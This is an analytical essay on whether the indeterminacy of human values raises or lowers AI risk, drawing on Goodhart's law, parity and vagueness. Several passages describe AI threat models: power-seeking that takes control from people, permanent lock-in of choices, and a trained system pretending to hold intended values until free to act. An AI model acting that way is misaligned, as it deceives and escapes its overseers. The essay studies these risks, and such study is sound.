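# Does the indeterminacy of human values make an AI catastrophe more or less likely?

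## What it means for values to give no verdict

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want or value. A powerful system that pursued something else could do enormous harm, which is the usual worry about misaligned AI. This worry tends to assume that there is a fact about what people value, which a system's objective can match or miss. Many philosophers doubt that such a fact covers every question. A person's values may settle that a flourishing society is better than a starving one, yet leave open how much comfort a society should give up to run its own affairs. Values are *indeterminate* when they leave some comparisons without a correct answer. A *verdict* is a ranking that they do settle (better, worse or exactly equal).

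On one view, the indeterminacy of human values reduces AI risk, because an AI cannot get those values wrong where they give no verdict. On another, it increases the risk, because the AI's behavior in those cases depends on something else, perhaps a quirk of training or the system's own drives, and because powerful systems tend to end up in the unfamiliar situations where human values are least determinate.

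### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers train AI systems on a stand-in, or *proxy*, such as the ratings people give to a system's answers. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Two of the paper's variants matter most for a *strong optimizer*, a system that searches very many options and takes the highest-scoring one.

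In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the option with the highest score also favors options whose noise happened to be high. The chosen option is probably good, but predictably less good than its score. This happens with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into states unlike those in which people have seen the proxy and the goal move together, and the relationship may fail there. For example, an instrument that measures ordinary winds well can read too low when gusts exceed what it was designed for, so its readings no longer track storm damage.

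Manheim and Garrabrant model the goal as a function that assigns a real number to every state of the world. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the goal ranks every pair of outcomes. A proxy fails when its number diverges from the goal's. If values are indeterminate, some pairs of outcomes have no ranking for the proxy to diverge from, and the model cannot represent that case.

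### Five situations that look alike

Suppose an AI system drafts two constitutions for a future society. Under Stewardship, machines make the large decisions, and people live long, comfortable lives and have some say in local matters. Under Self-Rule, people govern themselves and make mistakes that leave them poorer and sicker. Someone who has thought hard about the choice concludes that neither is better. She could be in any of five situations.

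1. Exact indifference: the two are precisely as good as each other, like two identical banknotes.
2. Ignorance: one of them is better, and she doesn't know which. Evidence about how people fare under machine government might tell her.
3. Incomparability: neither is better, and they aren't equal either, even with all the facts in.
4. Vagueness: "better" has blurred edges, as "bald" does, and this pair falls in the blur.
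5. Disagreement: she has a clear view, her neighbor has the opposite one, and she is answering for both of them.

To tell a tie from incomparability, we can improve one option slightly and see whether it wins. The philosopher Ruth Chang applies this test to desserts in *Hard Choices*. A diner finds neither the lemon sorbet nor the apple pie tastier, and then adds whipped cream to the pie. The pie is now tastier than it was, but the diner may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. If so, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty, because anything tastier than one of two equally tasty desserts must also be tastier than the other.

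The constitutions work the same way. Add a cure for the common cold to Stewardship. If the improved version still fails to beat Self-Rule, the original pair was no tie. (With the banknotes, one extra penny decides it.)

The test is less able to rule out ignorance. Chang replies that people have authority over some judgments about themselves. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache can have all the relevant information and still find that neither hurts less to her and that they don't hurt equally. But nobody has that authority over the good of a whole society. Where people lack it, Chang relies on practical certainty, which means being confident enough, given the stakes, that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. She concedes that higher stakes make this certainty harder to reach. Her case for ruling out ignorance is therefore weakest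 for the decisions people fear handing to a powerful AI.

### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, being *on a par*. *Hard Choices* explains parity through the difference in value between two options. When one option is better, the difference has some size and favors that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference favors neither option but still has some size, because they are good in such unlike ways.

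The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Chang's main argument that options on a par are comparable, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Suppose there is a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference along one dimension cannot turn comparability into incomparability, and concludes that Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. This premise looks a lot like the claim that one grain of sand cannot turn a non-heap into a heap, which leads to absurdity when applied repeatedly. Anyone who suspects that value words are vague has reason to distrust Chang's premise.

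Philosophers use "incomparable" in different ways. Chang calls options "incomparable" only when no relation of value holds between them, while Joseph Raz uses "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably. The broad sense, in which two options are incomparable whenever neither is better and they are not exactly equal, is more useful for AI because a system that ranks outcomes by a single score treats parity and the absence of any relation alike. In both cases, it either ranks one option higher or ranks them equal.

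The narrower distinction still matters for what a chooser may do. Chang holds that people can rationally *pick* between equals, but that they merely *plump*, without using reason, between options that bear no relation to each other. When options are on a par, people can put their will behind one and so create a new reason. It is hard to see how a machine's scoring rule could do this for them.

### Vagueness, and what "determinately better" means

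John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks cases like these need no new relation. If Self-Rule were prosperous enough, it would definitely be better than Stewardship, and if it were poor enough, it would definitely be worse. There is no definite answer in the zone between, and Broome argues that this is entirely due to vagueness.

He uses *supervaluationism*, a theory on which a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, each setting an exact boundary somewhere among the borderline cases. A claim is determinately true when it is true on every sharpening. For values, each sharpening is an *admissible value function*, a complete ranking of options compatible with everything the values settle. One option is *determinately better* than another when every admissible value function ranks it higher. The options that these functions rank differently form the *unsettled region*.

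Some made-up numbers help. Score each outcome for welfare and for self-government, and let *w* be the weight on welfare:

value = *w* × welfare + (1 − *w*) × self-government

Suppose the society's values rule out weights below 0.4 and above 0.6, and settle nothing further.

| Outcome | Welfare | Self-government | Value at *w* = 0.4 | Value at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
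| Stewardship with the cure | 7.2 | 3 | 4.68 | 5.52 |
| Self-Rule | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Comfortable captivity | 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Ruin | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Stewardship with the cure beats plain Stewardship at every admissible weight, so it is determinately better. It loses to Self-Rule at a weight of 0.4 but wins at 0.6. Its welfare score would have to rise above 8.5 for it to beat Self-Rule at every admissible weight.

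This example fits the pattern of the small-improvement test exactly, even though each function in it ranks every option and so leaves none incomparable. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. This seems right, since the test rules out a tie but leaves at least these two explanations open.

Broome has further arguments for vagueness, though he calls the formal ones inconclusive. He once relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is definite that X is not better than Y, but not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson persuaded him that this does not hold universally. In Elson's counterexample, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large for a holiday, and cares about size in no other way. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline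 case, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France. France is better on some sharpenings of "large", but it isn't definitely better, because on others neither country is large and they tie.

Broome puts more weight on the fact that the unsettled zone seems to have degrees. Plain Stewardship beats Self-Rule on half of the admissible range of weights. If its welfare score rises from 7 to 8, it wins on six-sevenths of the range, which brings it closer to being determinately better, though it still isn't. Vagueness explains these degrees without any additions, whereas a theory on which the two options are definitely unranked needs extra machinery to do so.

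Supervaluationism has the odd consequence that "Stewardship is better, or Self-Rule is better, or they are equal" is true even though no single part of it is true. The whole statement is true because every function makes one of the three parts true. The theory also leaves some vagueness, because which sharpenings count as admissible may itself be vague. For example, nobody's values are likely to fix the lower limit at 0.4 rather than 0.39.

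*Epistemicists*, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, say that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, they think there is an exact day on which a person stops being a child, but nobody can ever find out which. In the example, one weight is correct, perhaps 0.47, but nobody can ever know it. Critics find it miraculous that rough human words should pick out such precise lines. Epistemicists answer that ordinary logic requires the lines, and that people overestimate how much meaning depends on anyone deciding it. This matters a great deal for AI because, if epistemicists are right, there is a correct weight and a system can get it wrong, even though no one could ever show that it had.

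Some philosophers reject incomparability. *The Case for Comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2023) argues that all comparative expressions in natural language obey one rule: of any two things the comparison applies to, one is at least as good, tall or red as the other. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to those of its arguments that rest on the principle that anything good is better than anything not good. The dispute is unsettled, but vagueness would remain even if all values were comparable, since every function in the table obeys the rule.

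### When people disagree

A group can lack a verdict even if each member has one. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) discusses a dispute over Amazon's facial-recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that the system had falsely matched members of Congress with arrest photos, and concluded that it was unsafe for high-stakes uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such uses. Each side had a verdict, but they were applying different standards of safety.

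In the 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, the same three researchers extend Chang's parity from a single chooser to stakeholders with conflicting interests, and call the resulting choices political. The extension is useful to designers, who have to deal with such conflicts, but it blurs the difference between parity and disagreement. People with sharp, opposed values can reach the same deadlock even if none of them finds the options on a par. Formally, disagreement looks like supervaluation with people in place of sharpenings, since an option is better for the group when everyone ranks it higher. The resemblance ends when someone breaks the deadlock, because an outvoted person loses something, unlike a rejected sharpening.

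### Three kinds of bad outcome

We can call anything below 4 in the table a disaster. Ruin is then a disaster at every admissible weight, which makes it a *determinate catastrophe*. Uncertainty about how to trade comfort against freedom doesn't change this.

Comfortable captivity, in which people are well fed but have no say in anything, is a disaster at weights below 0.5 and tolerable above, so whether it counts as a catastrophe is unsettled. It is still determinately worse than Stewardship, and a system that chose captivity when Stewardship was available would be making a clear mistake. Chang objects to explaining hard choices by indeterminacy because, if it were indeterminate what to do, an arbitrary choice would always be rational. That would be little reassurance in choosing between captivity and Self-Rule, because the two are equal at a weight of 0.6 but captivity is a disaster at 0.4.

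The last kind of outcome only prevents people from choosing differently later. Suppose the society adopts Stewardship, which is not a disaster at any weight, and the system then makes the constitution impossible to amend. This is *lock-in*, in which an open question gets an answer that nobody can revise. The table gives the constitution the same scores whether or not it can be amended, because neither column measures the ability to change it.

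How much is lost by freezing one constitution depends on why there was no verdict. If the constitutions were exactly equal and stayed so, almost nothing is lost. If people were merely ignorant, they lose the benefit of every later discovery. If the two were on a par, later generations lose the chance to commit themselves to the other one, and if people disagreed, the losing side loses for good. It is also easy to mistake one of these situations for another. The *Vagueness* entry notes that many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no determinate answer. Whether indeterminate values make an AI catastrophe more or less likely therefore depends on which sense of "no verdict" is meant and which of these outcomes counts as the catastrophe.

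## The argument that indeterminacy removes the risk, and the argument that it adds to it

Both arguments came up in the comments on John Wentworth's forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which discusses whether a powerful AI would think in concepts that people could recognize. One commenter wrote that if there is no fact of the matter about what a person wants overall, there is also none about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so "there is no alignment problem". The commenter believed that people do want something overall, and seems to have meant the argument as a reason to doubt anyone who denies it.

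Another commenter did deny it, arguing that people's choices differ from the values they proclaim and that neither provides a framework that still works far from ordinary human circumstances. But the commenter did not conclude that the problem goes away, and called trusting an AI to extend such values correctly a "desperate gamble".

### The dissolving argument

Written out in full, the argument that indeterminacy removes the risk goes like this:

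1. A proxy fails when optimizing it opens a gap between the proxy and the true objective.
2. Where human values give no verdict, there is no true objective.
3. So where human values give no verdict, a proxy cannot fail.
4. The danger of misaligned AI is the danger of proxy failure.
5. So there is nothing to fear where human values give no verdict.

Claim 3 seems to follow from 1 and 2. If a society's values don't rank Stewardship against Self-Rule, a system that picks Self-Rule has not picked the wrong one. An epistemicist would reject premise 2, holding that there is a correct weight on welfare but nobody can discover it. The first commenter made the related point that someone's values being hard to infer from outside doesn't show that they aren't there.

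Even if we grant premise 2, the argument removes the alignment problem only for the comparisons that human values leave open, and those values can still settle many others. Ruin is a disaster at every admissible weight. A system that ranked outcomes only by welfare would put Comfortable captivity first in the table, although Stewardship beats it at every admissible weight. The argument would remove the whole alignment problem only if human values settled nothing at all, including whether mass starvation is bad.

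Premise 4 is also doubtful, because overruling one side of a dispute or making an answer permanent can cause losses that don't appear as a gap between a proxy and a true objective.

### The worsening argument

The argument that indeterminacy adds to the risk consists of four claims, and it is possible to accept some of them without the others:

1. Where human values are silent, a tie-breaker decides.
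2. A strong optimizer applies its tie-breaker consistently and at scale.
3. Optimization moves the world toward the unsettled region.
4. This raises the chance of an outcome that is determinately bad.

A *tie-breaker* is whatever decides between options when human values or human feedback do not. (The term is loose, since the options need not be equally good.) Any system that has to act seems to have one, because even tossing a coin or doing nothing leads to one outcome rather than another. It matters which tie-breaker the system has. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on AIs that learn human values, Charlie Steiner imagines an AI that resolves every deadlock in people's moral intuitions in favor of whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. No single decision this AI makes is clearly wrong, but the pattern seems bad.

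This follows from the claim about consistency and scale. People who face many hard choices tend to decide some one way and some the other, and different people lean differently, so the overall result is mixed. A single system that applies the same weighting of values to millions of such choices pushes them all in the same direction.

There may also be little to correct the weighting. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal if it gave good results on the cases covered in training. With ordinary misalignment, people might at least notice and object. Where human values are unsettled, people have no verdict on which to base an objection to any particular choice, though they might still object to the pattern of choices.

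### Why the last claim does not follow

Suppose a more powerful system searches for better constitutions and finds two. Grand Stewardship scores 20 for welfare and 5 for self-government, and Grand Self-Rule scores 5 and 20. With a weight of 0.4 on welfare, Grand Self-Rule wins by 14 to 11. With a weight of 0.6, Grand Stewardship wins by 14 to 11. The original constitutions were only 0.6 points apart at either end of the range, so the search has produced a choice on which the society's admissible value functions differ five times as much. Some quirk of the system's training then determines which constitution everyone lives under.

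In this story, the first three claims are all true and nothing terrible happens. Even the lower score, 11, is above the disaster threshold of 4. Anyone arguing for the fourth claim therefore has to explain how a tie-breaker causes harm when human values don't settle a choice. There are at least three possible explanations.

A society can drift through a series of moves, none of them determinately wrong, and end up determinately worse off than when it began. Suppose it starts with Stewardship plus the cure for the common cold. A system that weights welfare at 0.4 replaces this with Self-Rule. Its successor, which weights welfare at 0.6, replaces Self-Rule with Stewardship, but by then the cure has been lost. Neither replacement was determinately wrong, yet the society is now determinately worse off. A system that kept to a weight of 0.5 would have scored the starting point at 5.1 and Self-Rule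 at 5.0, and made no change. The consistency that sounded threatening in the second claim therefore gives some protection against drift.

*Power-seeking.* Money, computing power and control over people are useful for a great many goals. If that includes goals chosen by a tie-breaker, a system might take control away from people to pursue a goal when their values don't settle whether it is good. The loss of control could be determinately bad even if the goal wasn't.

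*Lock-in.* An answer that did no harm as an experiment may do a lot of harm once nobody can revise it.

Some researchers suspect that the link to disaster is much more general. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. If that were true, the details of the tie-breaker would hardly matter. But Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true, and ask which formal models could be used to investigate it.

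*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses a more specific version of the worry, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn reward on familiar inputs but lead to catastrophe on unfamiliar ones. The essay grants that the concern has real force but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability. If that is right, the risk depends heavily on how capable the AI is and how far its inputs are from familiar ones.

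### Concepts that come apart at extremes

Most of the support for the claim that optimization moves toward the unsettled region comes from thought experiments. The best known is in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He starts with two correlated measurements, arm strength and grip strength. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

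He thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries score highest in surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries score highest in surveys that ask how much positive emotion people feel. A child might learn the word "happy" from her father, who points to a millionaire with a loving family as a happy person, and her mother, who points to a prisoner in chronic pain as an unhappy one. These lessons don't determine whether happiness is a good opinion of one's life or positive emotion, because the examples fit both. If someone later asks her whether a satisfied but unemotional Finn is happier than a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she will probably have an opinion, produced by some accident of how she learned the word. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that their concepts differ slightly.

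Alexander then applies this to morality. Utilitarianism, religious ethics and rule-based ethics all condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to an extreme, he suggests, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious ethics would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then split toward opposite ends of the map.

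The train lines are a much more alarming picture than the grip-strength example, and Alexander notices the difference. The person with the strongest arm still has a very good grip, but someone who wants to fill the universe with hymns will not regard the heroin as a close second. Which picture is right matters a lot for AI. If values diverge only as much as arm and grip strength do, a system that maximizes one version of them still does well by the others.

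He wants to follow all the lines at once, and so finds both extremes repugnant. A commenter on the essay asked why he wasn't indifferent, if he had no real moral system for such cases. Another replied that gut reactions aren't the same as values. A person may feel more for cute animals than for ugly ones but decide, on reflection, that cuteness is irrelevant. In the same way, a person could recoil from both extremes without having values that rank them.

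Another explanation of the repugnance is that every admissible value function may give some weight to each concern, so that an outcome that sacrifices one concern entirely to the other is bad under all of them. Comfortable captivity lost to Stewardship at every weight for the same reason. If this explanation is right, both of Alexander's extremes are bad by his own values, and at most it is indeterminate which is worse. A system that ended up at either extreme would then be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the dissolving argument would give no reassurance.

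### An objection to the happiness example

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey disputes the assumption that the ingredients of happiness go together in ordinary life. Alexander counts a sense of meaning among these ingredients, but Guzey replies that the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle and that people give up positive emotion for meaning. He quotes a chief executive who describes both almost unbearable stress and more passion for his work than he had ever imagined, and a veteran who both hated and loved war.

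Guzey then undermines his own alternative by noting that he can think of other lives that are both enjoyable and meaningful, which would remove the trade-off. He complains that nobody can survey all the ways to live, so people choose examples that suit the story they already believe. He says the original argument has no force if the opposite story is just as easy to illustrate.

This is a fair criticism of the diagram, though a few quotations about start-ups and war can't establish a negative correlation any better than Alexander's examples establish a positive one. The objection does less damage than it may seem to the argument that indeterminacy adds to the risk. If meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary lives, then human values are already unsettled in familiar cases, and a tie-breaker is needed even without extreme optimization. The objection instead weakens the idea that only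 strange cases are a problem.

### How far the argument from extremes reaches

Carlsmith gives a more careful version of the argument, based on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose a slightly wrong objective completely stops agreeing with the true one in the much larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. Then you can't infer anything about an option's true value from its having the highest possible score on the wrong objective, and you would expect it to be about as good as an option drawn at random. He says this isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

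He also asks what the argument implies about people. The argument sets no minimum on how much values must differ to cause disaster, and people's values differ too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering, so their ideal future might be empty. Yet the two groups have similar brains and move in similar circles. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of people having wonderful experiences inside simulations, which Yudkowsky counts as a future without value. By the argument's logic, most people would be "paperclippers" to each other, as dangerous as the hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips.

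Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people, given such power, would do far better than paperclips. If he is right, values can diverge under strong optimization without the outcome being a catastrophe by anyone else's standards, and something must be missing from the argument. One could reply that the human case only looks better because nobody has ever had that much power. We don't yet have evidence to settle this, since no one has ever steered a whole civilization by their own values without opposition.

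The world may reach cases that human values don't settle even without an extreme search. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an AI operating in general settings will inevitably meet situations unlike those in its training, and that no reward function fixed in advance can be correct for all of them. A commenter on Steiner's sequence made a similar point about people, who sometimes have only unfamiliar options because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AIs to invent new technologies. A policy of staying with familiar cases is then impossible to follow.

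How strongly optimization favors disputed options also depends on how a system combines different models of a person's values. Steiner gives the example of planning a meal with ten models of your tastes. Nine of them rate a strange dish at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000. A system that averages the ratings gets about 102 and serves the dish, whereas a system that gives more weight to low ratings does not. So the claim that optimization moves toward the unsettled region holds only for some designs, and a designer could choose a different one.

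### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner set out to write about AI designs that avoid Goodhart's law, but became convinced that the usual framing, which compares a proxy with a person's "True Values", made him talk nonsense. People are physical systems, and an observer has to choose how to model them to say what they value. A comment on Wentworth's post illustrates this with a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at the right temperature. All three descriptions fit its behavior. Different reasonable models of a person also give different values, and Steiner denies that any one of these has to be the true one.

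He therefore replaces "Absolute Goodhart", the gap between a proxy and the true values, with "Relative Goodhart", in which one inferred set of values diverges from other reasonable ones. The mathematics of the old arguments mostly carries over, but it now shows that inferred sets of values diverge from each other under optimization, rather than that a proxy diverges from the true values.

The last post in the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*, lists ways an AI could behave badly on this picture. It might model people in a way they disapprove of, or resolve conflicts between models in a way they don't like. It might also push the world into a state where modeling people as having preferences breaks down. Steiner says that the whole notion of human preferences collapses in the states on which the models disagree, and that this is bad. He doesn't think those states include any wonderful but indescribable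 future.

If there are no true values, calling an outcome bad requires some other standard. Steiner bases one on *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about their own preferences, including how others should interpret them and resolve conflicts between them. He thinks people generally prefer to keep the world within the range where their preferences make sense. If they do, moving the world out of that range would be a definite mistake by their own values, even if those values can't rank the possible outcomes.

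The route depends on the meta-preference, which an observer has to infer from what people say and do. Steiner accepts that meta-preferences, too, are limited in scope and can conflict. Some people would happily give up familiar human life for something stranger, and their values may not determine whether leaving the familiar range would be bad. Steiner is also less pessimistic than his list suggests, because he thinks an AI's values only have to fall somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that fit people reasonably well, which is easier than matching one exact set.

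### Does a missing objective make things even worse?

A commenter under the introduction to the sequence thought that Goodhart arguments don't depend on true values existing. The commenter called them impossibility results, and said that someone proving something impossible should grant the other side as much as possible. Here, that means granting that true values exist and showing that optimizing a proxy still goes wrong. If there are no true values, the commenter wrote, the difficulty "gets even worse (or different at the very least)".

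Reasoning of this kind often works. If a car can't cross the desert with a full tank, it can't cross with half a tank, because a full tank only makes the trip easier.

The assumption of a true objective is different because it both helps and hurts the AI's designers. It gives them something to aim at, but it also creates a standard by which their system can fail. Without a true objective, the system can't fail in that way, as the dissolving argument says. So the commenter can't simply conclude that dropping the assumption makes matters worse.

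The reasoning can be repaired, though, without assuming that any one admissible value function is the true objective. It can be applied to each of them in turn, as if that one were true. Suppose a Goodhart argument shows that strongly optimizing some proxy leads to disaster by the standard of any objective that differs from the proxy. If the proxy differs from every admissible value function, the outcome is a disaster by the standard of all of them, and is therefore a determinate catastrophe.

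There is an exception when the proxy matches one of the admissible functions. A system that weights welfare at 0.5 in the constitution example is optimizing such a function. It chooses the best available option by that function's standard, so no alternative can be determinately better. This doesn't hold for a system that counts only welfare, and an alternative can be determinately better than the option it chooses. The dissolving argument therefore applies only to the first system, and its relevance depends largely on how likely training is to produce one like it.

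Most of the Goodhart arguments aren't impossibility results, although the reasoning above assumes they are. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways in which further optimization becomes "ineffective or harmful", and an optimizer can be ineffective without causing a catastrophe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and warns that without such a limit, continued optimization is likely to end in an irreversible loss of control. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how near the breaking point is or whether indeterminate values bring it nearer.

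## The reply that many outcomes are acceptable

According to the dissolving argument, an AI cannot miss a target that doesn't exist. A more modest reply is that the target exists but is large. If a society's values leave much open, they permit many outcomes, and an AI can reach one of these without matching anyone's exact values. In the constitution example, a designer would find it almost impossible to give welfare a weight of exactly 0.47, but much easier to give it one somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

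### Human values as a region

Grace (2022) supports this reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by arguing that people's values would probably differ somewhat even after unlimited reflection, so "human values" covers a range rather than a single point. If an AI's values fall within that range, we should expect the future it creates to be no worse than one that other people would have created. One person's values may also cover a range, because the conclusions she reaches after long reflection could depend on chance events during that reflection. A slightly misaligned AI might have exactly the values she would have reached on another occasion.

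Grace also describes a larger region of creatures whose values are wrong but whose incentives lead them to behave acceptably. Very bad people usually do nothing terrible, because it wouldn't benefit them. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AIs.

Even if nobody can align an AI perfectly, it therefore doesn't follow that AI will be disastrous. The outcome depends on whether developers can get close enough, and Grace says nobody knows how close that is. She sees two ways an AI's values could end up different from human ones. First, a finite set of training examples never determines the intended values exactly, though more data should reduce the error. Second, training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Such a system could value almost anything, so a wide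 range of acceptable values would offer little protection.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that they disappear under a slightly different version of the case for risk. They also think that current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. This second claim concerns how far training will miss its target, and one can accept it while agreeing with Grace that a range of outcomes would be acceptable.

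### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

Yudkowsky has argued that value is *fragile*, meaning that the loss of a single component can make the future worthless. His best-known example is a mind that shares every human value except boredom and so replays one perfect experience forever. If the missing component is contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If it is consciousness, the future might be full of activity that nobody experiences.

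Grace replies that these examples remove a component entirely, which shows little about small errors. By the same reasoning, you could call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might likewise forget boredom, while a system that learns from data is more likely to get each component slightly wrong. She finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

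Yudkowsky sometimes also makes the stronger claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly. This claim does cover small errors, but it needs an argument.

The comparison with faces is incomplete because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they often get something that looks like noise to a person. A system could therefore model ordinary good lives very well and still give its highest score to something horrible.

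Whether a small error is safe depends on where it is small. Suppose two value functions, *u* and *v*, never differ by more than ε on any option the system can reach. The system picks *x*, the best option according to *u*, while *y* is the best according to *v*. Then:

*v*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*x*) − ε ≥ *u*(*y*) − ε ≥ *v*(*y*) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the two functions are close, and the middle step holds because *x* maximizes *u*. The system's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option as measured by *v*, however hard the system searches.

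A small change in weight can still change the choice completely. A society adopts Grand Self-Rule if it gives welfare a weight of 0.49, and Grand Stewardship if the weight is 0.51. Life under the two constitutions would be very different. But at a weight of 0.49, Grand Self-Rule scores 12.65 and Grand Stewardship 12.35, so choosing Grand Stewardship would lower the score by only 0.3 points.

Grace's optimism is justified if an AI's errors are small across all the options available to it. Yudkowsky worries that the errors could be small on familiar options but enormous on an unfamiliar one, and good performance in training can't rule this out.

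### If small differences are disastrous, people are dangerous too

Carlsmith objects that the argument from extreme optimization would count against most people as well as the AIs, even people who almost agree with each other. He imagines classical utilitarians splitting, after reflection, into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, which he labels "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". If happiness really loses value rapidly as it is altered, each group should see the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless.

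The same logic applies to your future self, who would be a danger by your present standards if reading a book or falling in love shifted your values even slightly. The only safe ruler of the universe would then be you, as you are at this moment. Carlsmith describes this as a deeper kind of atheism because it puts no trust in anyone or anything beyond the present self. He doesn't endorse it or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he argues that some common assumptions about AI risk lead toward it unless something counters them.

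One way to stop them is to suppose that people's values would converge if they reflected enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Convergence might not help with selfish values. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants good things for Sally, their values have the same form but still conflict.

The argument has an odd consequence for indeterminate values. A person whose values permit any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 has infinitely many admissible value functions. If every small difference between value functions were disastrous under strong optimization, optimizing any one of hers would produce a disaster according to nearly all the others. Strong optimization would then almost never lead to a determinately acceptable outcome, even if an AI followed her values as faithfully as possible.

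This would be a strong argument that indeterminacy makes matters worse, but it assumes that small differences are always disastrous. The 2ε bound shows that they aren't, provided they stay small on every reachable option. So an admissible function can stand in for its close neighbors with little loss, and so can an AI's slightly wrong function if it is close in this sense. Human values might differ from each other only slightly on every reachable option, while an AI's learned values differ from them greatly on some. That would explain why Carlsmith can reasonably expect many people to produce outcomes far better than paperclips without expecting the same of an AI. But people's shared bodies and upbringings aren't enough to show that human and AI values differ in these ways.

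According to AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about AI risk, people who agree about what is good in today's world might choose outcomes that others consider catastrophic if they had much more power. AI may give some of them that power. Grace's comparison, "no worse than what other people would do", is therefore reassuring only if what other people would do is acceptable. AI Impacts lists two replies. One is that human values may be reasonably similar, perhaps after much reflection. The other is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

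Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent as an unopposed dictator who optimizes the whole universe. People have always had different values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining total power. A commenter on his essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for you, ordinary population growth would be bad for you too. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but allowed that the details matter, such as whether AIs form a coalition against humans.

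Carlsmith also notes that dividing up power is not enough. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may strike a bargain that leaves people out. Someone who cares about human welfare has to hold at least some of the power.

### Acceptable outcomes and near-best ones

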